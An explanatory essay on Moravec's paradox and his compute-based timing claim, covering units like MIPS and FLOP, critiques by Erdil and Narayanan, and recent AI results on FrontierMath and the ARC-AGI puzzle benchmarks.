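# Moravec's paradox and the point at which machine computation overtakes human brainpower

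## Moravec's two claims and the units they are stated in

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, are harder to give machines than skills people find difficult, such as chess. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for whom it is named, also claimed that machines will match the human mind roughly when their computing power matches the brain's. He argued for both claims in his book *Mind Children* (1988). People often conflate the two when they talk about machines "overtaking" brains, a phrase with at least four meanings.

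Moravec was born in Kautzen, Austria, in 1948 and moved to Canada with his family in 1953. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University under John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1980 he joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. By then he had co-founded a robotics company, Seegrid, and published a second book, *Robot*. He was largely absent from public debate after that. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), citing a July 2026 profile in *New York* magazine, reports that he was living in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. According to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*, the profile's author was the first reporter in years to interview him.

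Moravec's views grew out of work on a slow robot called the Stanford Cart. It was a wheeled platform with a television camera, and a mainframe steered it by remote control. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes how the Cart crossed a cluttered room one metre at a time, stopping for about 15 minutes before each move while the mainframe processed the camera images. Twenty such steps took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted. Driving straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon took much less computation and needed pauses of only 15 seconds. A later robot at Carnegie Mellon, Neptune, crossed a room in under an hour. Moravec estimated that an outdoor robot travelling at a few kilometres an hour would need processing about 100 times faster than the laboratory's mainframes provided.

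The first AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved problems in narrow domains nearly as well as people, almost at the first attempt. When researchers then connected more powerful computers to a camera and a mechanical arm, the systems could only sometimes find and pick up a bright block on a dark table.

### The two claims and their common premise

The paradox is usually summarized as saying that what is easy for people is often hard for robots, and vice versa. A skill can be hard to program, because nobody can write down how people do it, or hard to compute, because the steps are known but there are too many of them. Moravec's work on the Cart taught him mostly about the second kind of difficulty, which shrinks as computers get faster. He therefore never took the paradox to mean that machines could not see or walk. He attributed it to evolution, because perception and movement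 are very old skills and abstract thought is a recent one.

The second claim concerns timing. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and his slogan was that with enough power anything can fly. This put him at odds with his teacher, McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth workshop's 1955 proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Infobae, the proposal held that the obstacle was programmers' inability to write the right program, not the machines' capacity.

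Moravec claimed that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, which is weaker than claiming that it guarantees progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether it would then make sense to dismiss most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would take over in extreme cases, such as when a few people were suddenly given enormous computing power. He held only that computing power was the limiting factor under the conditions of the time, and he assumed that progress would also take a good deal of engineering trial and error.

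Both claims rest on one premise, which Moravec put to Hanson as "Most of our intuitive smarts is unconscious". On this view, the reasoning that people notice themselves doing is small compared with the computation they do not notice, such as picking out edges, keeping balance and recognising a face. If so, a program that copies only the conscious reasoning can run on a weak computer, which explains the paradox. A machine that does everything a person does must also perform the unconscious computation, which leads to the claim about timing.

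The premise does not quite prove either claim, and the timing claim needs more support than the paradox because it assumes that computing power is what is scarce. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had chosen fields they believed were limited by how much a program knew, where faster processors might change little. Moravec himself thought that the unconscious part of intelligence needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. Someone can therefore consistently accept the paradox and reject the timing claim.

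Neither claim depends on a particular way of building AI, so Moravec's wrong guess about the method doesn't undermine them. He expected advanced systems to consist of hand-designed modules. Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few doors away at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec considered the work a dead end.

### Instructions, FLOP, precision and orders of magnitude

Moravec's unit is the MIPS, one million instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a computer, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or checking whether one is larger. Adding up a supermarket receipt takes about three instructions a line (read the price, add it to the running total, check whether any lines remain), so a 1-MIPS computer could process about 300,000 lines per second.

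A good camera picture has about a million points, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that detecting an edge or a movement at one point takes a few hundred instructions. At 1 MIPS, one pass over the picture therefore takes several minutes. He recalled that on such machines just scanning an image took seconds and serious analysis took hours, while human vision did far more, many times a second.

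MIPS is a rough unit. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher who commented in the same exchange as Hanson, objected that the figure depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, since one instruction on one machine may do the work of several on another, but he accepted it for lack of a better measure. Moravec answered that he used MIPS as a convenient common notation and that his various benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is a fair defence of using MIPS to compare computers, but it doesn't settle how many MIPS would match a brain.

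More recent work mostly counts floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Multiplying 1.35 kilograms of apples by a price of 2.40 per kilogram is one FLOP, and adding the result to the bill is another. Engineers prefer this unit for AI because the computation in neural networks consists almost entirely of such multiplications and additions. There is no fixed conversion between FLOP/s and MIPS, because many instructions involve no arithmetic and a single instruction on a modern chip can perform hundreds of floating-point operations. Treating 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) as 10^14 FLOP/s is a convention, acceptable only when an error of several times doesn't matter.

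A FLOP/s figure also needs a stated precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses to hold each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit number only two or three, but that is enough for most work with neural networks. A chip can multiply less precise numbers faster, so its FLOP/s figure is higher at lower precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and roughly twice that at 8. Correct figures for the same chip can therefore differ by a factor of two or more.

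An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A person walks at 5 kilometres an hour, a car in town does 50, and a propeller airliner does 500, so each step up is one order of magnitude. Uncertain quantities are easier to handle as exponents of ten, because multiplying the quantities only requires adding their exponents. The brain estimate in Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power*, for example, is the product of 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and 10^2 firings a second. The exponents add up to 17, which the author lowers to 16 because every figure was a maximum.

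Moravec's 100 million MIPS corresponds to 14 on that scale, so the two estimates differ a hundredfold. This difference affects the predicted date of a match less than its size suggests. If computers gain 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade at a given price, as assumed on the Foresight page, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by four years, and a hundredfold error by eight.

### Special-purpose devices and universal computers

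Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, scored animals, people and machines by the smallest universal computer that could mimic their behaviour. Unlike a special-purpose device, which does one kind of task, a universal computer can imitate any other computer, given the right program and enough time and memory. Rating a brain at 100 million MIPS means that a suitably programmed universal computer of that speed could do what the brain does, not that the brain literally executes instructions. Moravec rejected counting the switching events of neurons because, he argued, the result of a computation matters and "not the fuss in doing it".

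Moravec's example of a lopsided machine was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have, but for any other purpose it was a 1,000-MIPS machine.

Moravec put a person's ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. Against 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, the gap is at least 14 orders of magnitude. As Moravec described it, a person doing arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems to process about one digit a second. He imagined the brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. Such a brain would outcalculate the early computers a millionfold. Moravec's *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* attributes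 the paradox to the fact that the brain is not a universal machine, so computers seemed far superior when people compared them with human calculation.

A universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of a device built for one task, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes instead of replacing it. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also joined the 1998 exchange, thought that reprogrammable chips might avoid this trade-off. He guessed that one $20 chip could hold one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators, so less than $6,000 of parts would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for any purpose. In that case, he concluded, the hardware for human-level AI already existed.

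That step is doubtful because a computer's performance on a task that suits it is a poor guide to its performance on other tasks, as Moravec himself found. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The program had to keep realigning two separate grids of data, so the processors spent their time passing messages. He never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

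The same caution applies to present-day AI chips. An H100 is programmable, but it reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only on large blocks of multiplications and additions. It achieves a small fraction of that speed on a program full of branching decisions. That figure is therefore closer in kind to the 3 million MIPS of Deep Blue's chess chips than to the 1,000 MIPS.

### Four different crossing points

If the question is who is faster at sums, machines overtook people around 1950. Most arguments about overtaking concern one of these events instead:

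1. The most powerful machine in existence computes as much per second as one human brain, whatever the machine costs.
2. A cheap machine, at a price that a household or a small laboratory can pay, computes as much per second as one human brain.
3. All the machines in the world together compute more than all human brains together.
4. Machines produce more of something countable, such as words, than people do.

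The events on the first two lines are both cases of single-brain parity, the point at which one machine, at a stated price, computes as much per second as one brain is estimated to. The term means little without the price. Moravec gave a simple example in his exchange with Hanson. Suppose a computer costing $100,000 a year delivers 100 MIPS in the first year, the power available for the same money doubles annually, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Ordinary researchers then have enough power in year 20. A few researchers with machines costing $10 million a year have it in year 14, and may wait several more years before many people can afford the result. People could be right about both hardware and brains and still disagree about whether machines had caught up.

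The "Moravecian transition" is the point at which the total computation of machines exceeds that of human brains. The phrase is not Moravec's, and his estimates compare one machine with one brain. The total depends on the number of machines as well as the power of each, so the date of the transition need not be close to the other dates. A single supercomputer equal to a brain adds the equivalent of one person to a world of eight billion, while enough weaker machines could exceed humanity's total even if none of them matched a brain.

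Comparing the output of machines and people does not measure how much either computes. By Moravec's account, the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks with no more computing power than he estimated for an insect. If he is right that most of the brain's computation goes into things people do without noticing, then writing uses only a small part of a person's brainpower, and machines could write more than all of humanity while computing far less than human brains do.

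## The argument that perception is harder for machines than reasoning

Moravec's premise, that most of the brain's work goes unnoticed, leaves open why seeing should take so much of that work and chess so little. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, explained the difference by evolution, in four steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, the ancestors of human beings lived or died by how well they saw and moved. Natural selection kept the improvements, so people are now extremely good at both.
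2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it.
3. The old skills run on large parts of the brain that are efficiently organised for the job, and the parts that do the reasoning are not. A machine therefore needs far more computing power, and better programs, to match people at seeing than at chess.
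4. People overlook all this. Perception works unconsciously and everybody has it, so seeing feels like no work at all and chess feels like a lot.

The last step explains only why the paradox surprised people. The first three would hold even if everyone could watch their own visual system at work.

The point about how the brain is organised comes from a later essay, *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). In it, Moravec estimated that an average computer of the time was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. His example for arithmetic was William Shanks, who spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits. Shanks published the result in 1873, with every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than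 a billion digits during a test run of a few months. For chess, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level as long as somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

In this argument, a task is "hard" if it is difficult for a machine to match a person at it. Chess is complex, and no machine plays it perfectly. If Moravec was right, computers caught up with human players early because people play chess with brains that evolved for other things, and so set a low standard.

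Moravec's evidence that moving around requires a large brain came from comparing animals. He noted in 1984 that most molluscs are shellfish that stay in one place, while their relatives the octopus and the squid travel, and have big brains and excellent eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates. He estimated that stationary animals have about a hundred neurons and slugs and worms about a thousand, and thought that forming images from the eyes took a billion neurons by itself. This is decent evidence that perception and movement need a lot of machinery, but it doesn't show whether reasoning needs little.

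In *Mind Children*, Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, a machine without that knowledge should reason badly about anything outside a tidy, closed problem. Moravec accepted this implication. In 1991 he complained that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles, and he classed common sense with perception among the things computers did a million times worse than people. He considered reasoning easy for machines only when it was formal and used clean information that somebody had prepared.

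### Minsky, Brooks, Pinker and Newell

Several other researchers described the same pattern with different emphases. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, focused on introspection. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and that people notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work flawlessly. A programmer who starts from introspection will therefore underestimate the parts that need the most work.

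Rodney Brooks, a roboticist also at MIT, blamed the researchers. He wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers took intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They didn't count telling a coffee cup from a chair, because a four-year-old could do it. In the 1980s Brooks had reacted by trying to build robots that sensed and acted without any cognition.

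The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote the most quoted version in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he said the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Read literally, this claim covers all problems, so it is broader than Moravec's comparison of two kinds of skill.

Allen Newell, who had written some of the first reasoning programs with Herbert Simon, called the idea a myth. Newell (1983) traced it to the years from 1955 to 1965, when research on machine intelligence split in two. Researchers with an engineering background, who thought in continuous quantities, worked on recognising letters, speech and images. Their typical machine was Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network. Researchers who thought in symbols and programs worked on games, theorems and puzzles. They became the AI community, and recognition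 seemed intellectually shallow to them. Because of that, Newell wrote, "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. In this view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

Newell, who belonged to one of the two camps, gave no argument in that passage that the belief was false. Moravec later told Hanson that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by modelling only the conscious surface of thought. Newell cannot have been answering *Mind Children*, because he had finished the text by November 1982, the date on the report version, *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. The belief was therefore in circulation long before Moravec's book explained it. Newell's history also shows how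 much the boundaries of the field depended on taste. By 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

### The landscape and the flood

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated the argument by comparing human skills to a landscape in which height represents how good people are at each skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computer performance is water slowly flooding the land. Around 1950 it began to cover the lowlands, as computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

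The picture implies an order of automation. Moravec wrote that everybody lives on the peaks and only a few people work each patch of the lower ground. The water therefore reaches specialists first. Clerks lose their work, then machines catch up with chess players and mathematicians. The skills that nearly everyone has hold out longest, which implies that a logic professor's work would be automated before a furniture mover's.

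The order in which the water covers the skills depends on the assumptions that each skill has a single height and that the water stands equally high everywhere. Moravec justified the second assumption by pointing out that computers are universal machines. Deep Blue already fit that assumption poorly, because its special chips raised the water only over chess. The more engineers build hardware or collect training data for one kind of task, the less useful the picture is for predicting which task comes next.

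### Computation, programming and timing

A task can be called hard for machines because it takes a lot of computation, because it is difficult to program, or because machines take it over late. Moravec's flood metaphor combines these three meanings, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Working programs show how much computation reasoning and perception take. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which comes to about 150 trillion instructions. If a brain is worth 100 million MIPS, as he estimated, it does that much computation in a second and a half. The proof therefore took little computation by the brain's standard, as the paradox would predict, but some perception tasks took even less. Moravec also reports that vision programs could find an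 object in a cluttered bin in about an hour at 10 MIPS, which is 36 billion instructions, about four thousand times fewer than the proof. Perception needs more computing power mainly because its results are needed sooner. A robot has to find each object within a few seconds, which takes about 10,000 MIPS, while a mathematician can wait five weeks for a proof.

Counting a program's instructions does not measure how hard the program was to find. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool and admitted that nobody had measured the depth. He wrote that programs with humanlike intelligence might run on the computers of the day but take world-class geniuses lifetimes to devise, or might need many times more computing power and also be superhumanly difficult to devise.

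In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) proposed that evolutionary time gives a rough estimate of engineering difficulty. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and self-contained robots made similar progress in about 20 years, so ten million years of evolution equal one year of engineering. By this rule, abstract thought, which he put at less than 100,000 years old, should take less than four days to automate. The work has taken far longer. Either the rule fails for recent skills, or abstract thought was a small addition to abilities that already existed, in which case the estimate is of little use for a machine that lacks them.

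Learning lets computing power replace some programming, because with enough power and examples, programmers don't need to know how the task is done. In the 1998 paper, Moravec observed that the best 1-MIPS vision programs were carefully hand-crafted, but that by 100 MIPS a program had so many parameters that learning adjusted them better than programmers could.

When machines take over a task also depends on money. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec pointed out that the computer in a mobile robot could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour. An hour on a supercomputer cost at least $500, so even a perfect driving program would have put no drivers out of work if it needed a supercomputer. The late automation of a job is therefore weak evidence that the job was hard for machines.

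### Epoch AI's version: old skills under strong selection

Erdil (2024) gives a careful modern version of the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He thought Moravec's explanation captured something important, but that the age of a skill was not enough to explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old, for instance, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He called his own account speculative.

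Erdil first considers how much evolution could have stored in the brain. He treats the brain as a neural network with about 100 trillion connections, which take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. (Two bits per base pair would give 750 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is therefore at least a hundred thousand times too small to specify the connections. It can only encode the brain's general architecture, the way it learns and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. On this argument, the billion years of experience that Moravec says the brain encodes gave us a good way of learning to see, but little record of what earlier animals saw.

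Researchers at Epoch AI attribute differences in performance between AI systems to computation, data and algorithms. Erdil estimates that a brain uses the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in its first thirty years, and judges that the leading AI systems use at least as much computation and learn from much more data. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better.

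It cannot have better algorithms for everything, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. To pick out the skills for which it does, Erdil uses two criteria:

- The skill is old. Selection works slowly: even in the laboratory, bacteria that resist an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to predominate.
- Doing it better was very valuable for survival and reproduction throughout that time.

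Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees does not meet the first. Communication does not meet the second, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

Erdil also has a different explanation of why the paradox surprises people. Strong natural selection for an ability leaves little variation between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than their neighbour's, while one mathematician may well be ten times more productive than another. People judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than the typical one, so they rate chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. His rule of thumb is that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal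 training, the earlier machines should take over the task.

On this basis he expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, and of software engineering, novels, music and digital art. He also expected AI to do substantial parts of senior managers' work, though law and custom would keep people in the posts. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because it needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also mostly work in person, but this would not delay automation in the same way because their jobs require no complex perception or movement.

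The premise about data is the weak point. It holds for text, since a language model reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime. It is doubtful for the skills the paradox concerns, because the internet contains few records of how firmly to grip a wet glass. A robot may handle the glass badly because it has too few examples, even if it learns as efficiently as a child. Erdil takes data into account when he predicts the order in which tasks will be automated, but if a lack of data can explain a failure, the failure is not evidence that evolution found a better algorithm.

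Vision is also an awkward case for him. By his own dating, software matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, before fluent chatbots arrived. Vision is ancient and under strong selection, and language is neither, so by his two criteria chatbots should have come first. He could reply that outlining objects is a small part of seeing, or that suitable data and methods became available earlier for images. Both replies are reasonable, but each makes the theory easier to fit to any outcome.

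The rule of thumb about variation has exceptions too. Nearly all adults add single digits equally well, but the task is also very easy for machines. Erdil recommends the rule only as one signal among many, which seems right.

Moravec and Erdil disagree most clearly about social skills. Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last skills machines would master, while Erdil expects machines to do well early at communication and much of management. The two criteria do not really settle who is right, because the ability to read other people's intentions is evolutionarily old, and nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on it a million years ago.

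### Whether people picked the examples that fit

All of this assumes that there is a pattern to explain, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how difficult each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. Researchers have instead discussed the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible combinations of easy and hard. The table gives examples of all four, most of them his.

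| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is; playing noughts and crosses; adding single digits | Playing football; folding clothes; loading a dishwasher |
| Hard for people | Searching the web; multiplying ten-digit numbers; playing chess at grandmaster level | Predicting stock prices; spotting hit songs in advance; reading undeciphered scripts |

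Programmers solve thousands of top-left tasks every day, and nobody writes papers about them. Serious researchers mostly avoid the bottom right because they make no progress there. Football attracts researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search attracts investment because it is so useful. Looking only at the cells that contain football and web search will show a strong inverse relation, whatever the full table looks like. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on, but that it cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

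He also puts NP-complete problems in the bottom right. These are problems for which no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. The example is weaker than it looks, because finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-complete in its standard form, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through thousands of cities, which no person could do.

The best reply to Narayanan is that Moravec's own claim is narrower. He compared perception and movement with formal reasoning, and researchers began working on both before they knew which would be harder. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI around 1970, had to do both. According to Moravec, its builders cared about logical planning and left vision and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates. The planning program, STRIPS, could work out that, to push a block off a platform, the robot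 should find a wedge, push it against the platform and drive up it. The vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. Choosing interesting results afterwards cannot explain that difference. The division of labour might explain some of it, if less experienced people did the vision work, and so might the simplicity of the world STRIPS planned for, which had clean walls and a few large blocks.

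Narayanan's test also has a problem, because nobody can sample "all possible tasks." A tester could make people's and machines' difficulties agree as closely as desired by adding thousands of trivial tasks, like measuring brightness, or thousands of hopeless ones. A fair test would have to fix the list before looking at what machines can do, for instance by taking every task in an official catalogue of occupations. Narayanan is right that nobody has tested the general version of the paradox, but until somebody runs such a test, his conclusion that the paradox has no predictive power is also untested.

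Narayanan's argument about reasoning is stronger. Programs like STRIPS work well only in closed domains with fully specified rules, and they fail quickly on real problems, where reasoning needs common sense. Since common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, he argues, reasoning was never easy for them. Moravec would have agreed with much of this, given his example of the antibiotic and the bicycle, but the two disagree about the cause. Narayanan suggests that machines may be limited in law or medicine by the lack of a quick, accurate way to check millions of answers, or by the limits of what anybody knows about the world, neither of which has to do with biology.

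Ease of checking is an alternative to the evolutionary account because it can predict a different order in which machines master skills. Walking is ancient but easy to check, since a simulated robot either falls over or stays up, while legal argument is recent but hard to check. Machines should master legal argument first if the evolutionary account is right, but walking first if ease of checking determines the order.

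Narayanan's other example is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 or 2013. This is largely consistent with Moravec's view, since he expected computer vision to improve once computers became fast enough, and Narayanan himself attributes the delay to the late use of graphics processors. But the example does give people less reason to find the paradox reassuring. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before *Mind Children* appeared, and a reader in 1988 had no way of knowing that. A breakthrough in robotics could arrive with as little warning.

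### Whether people remember only the surprises

A second criticism is that the paradox may reflect which examples people remember. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a grandmaster but cannot pick up the pieces makes a better story than one that adds single digits or fails to predict a war. If people remember only the surprising cases, they will think that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse, when the two kinds of difficulty may have little to do with each other. In that case, knowing that people find a task easy would be little help in predicting whether it is hard for a machine.

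Against Pinker's version this criticism seems to me decisive — no collection of striking examples can establish a rule about all problems.

 It does less harm to Moravec's narrower comparison, and there are two replies on his behalf.

Erdil offers one of them. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other. Natural selection obscures this connection because it works slowly and favors some skills over others. The connection should reappear once we correct for how long and how strongly selection acted on each skill.

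The other reply is that difficulty has no single scale. Within one skill, the same tasks are usually harder for both people and machines. Multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example, takes both of them more steps than multiplying three-digit numbers. But the range from easy to very hard for a person is a small part of the possible range. Holding three numbers in mind is easy, and holding thirty, only ten times as many, is close to impossible. By Moravec's figures, computers in 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception, a spread of a trillion. With differences that large, machines can do either nearly everything people do within a skill or almost none of it. The skill then looks either trivial or hopeless for computers, and it goes from hopeless to trivial fairly quickly when machines improve, as object recognition did.

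## The paradox tested against what machines can do

AI models went from solving almost none of the research-level problems in FrontierMath, the best-known test of research mathematics, to solving nearly all of them in about fourteen months. FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Later that year OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run, or 13%, and only nine problems had ever been solved by any model, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one problem.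 QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. Epoch released a second version on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected Tier 4 problems and 7 removed ones, which leaves 43. Faulty problems mostly lower scores. If no model could get credit for any of those 19, a model that solved every other problem would have scored about 62% on the original set. The corrections can therefore explain only part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

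OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch scored in 2025, along with their solutions, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But GPT-5 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Over two runs, it solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had held back and three of the other 28. A model that misses only one of the 48 must have solved at least 19 of the 20 held-back problems.

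These scores only just fit the half of the paradox about hard things being easy for machines, because machines managed research mathematics long after chess. FrontierMath also poses the mathematics in a form that suits them. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and the models may run short Python programs before submitting one. They don't have to choose a question worth answering or write a proof that would convince a referee.

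### Puzzles designed to be easy for people

Testing the other half of the paradox requires tasks that people find easy. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a set of them in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that objects fall. No puzzle requires language or factual knowledge.

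OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on these puzzles in late 2024, at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with harder ones that combine several rules. In one, the solver must cut out a framed part of the grid, resize some coloured shapes and fit each shape into the hole that matches it. The researchers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who succeeded in 62% of their attempts. A successful attempt typically took a little over two minutes. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

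In May 2025 the best machine score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise. It came from the publicly released o3, which scored 53% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by the end of the year a team from Nvidia had won a competition that limited each entrant's computing power, with a score of 24.03%. In February 2026 Google announced a score of 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had no such limit. The older puzzles had meanwhile become cheap to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle.

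Some of this progress may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that companies trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers, correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

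The foundation's third test, launched in March 2026, is harder to practise for. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player gets a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but no instructions or stated goal. A person might press a key, see a block slide, notice that it stops at a wall, and gradually work out what ends the level. Most of the games used for scoring are secret and deliberately different from the public ones.

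The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical person who finished it needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count more than early ones. A model that scores 0.5% may have won no games and only finished a few early levels, using far more moves than a person would.

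The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished every level, though for many games six or more did. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each game at first sight, which makes the games easy, but in a weaker sense than seeing and walking, which everybody can do.

Comparing the models' scores takes some care because they can be affected by the harness, the software that shows a model the game and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's official harness, now called the Standard harness, is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to this harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3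 benchmark* (2026) describes the results when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older parts of the game. ARC Prize has since also tested with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which lets a model use such features of its maker's software.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on secret games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
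| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Official | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

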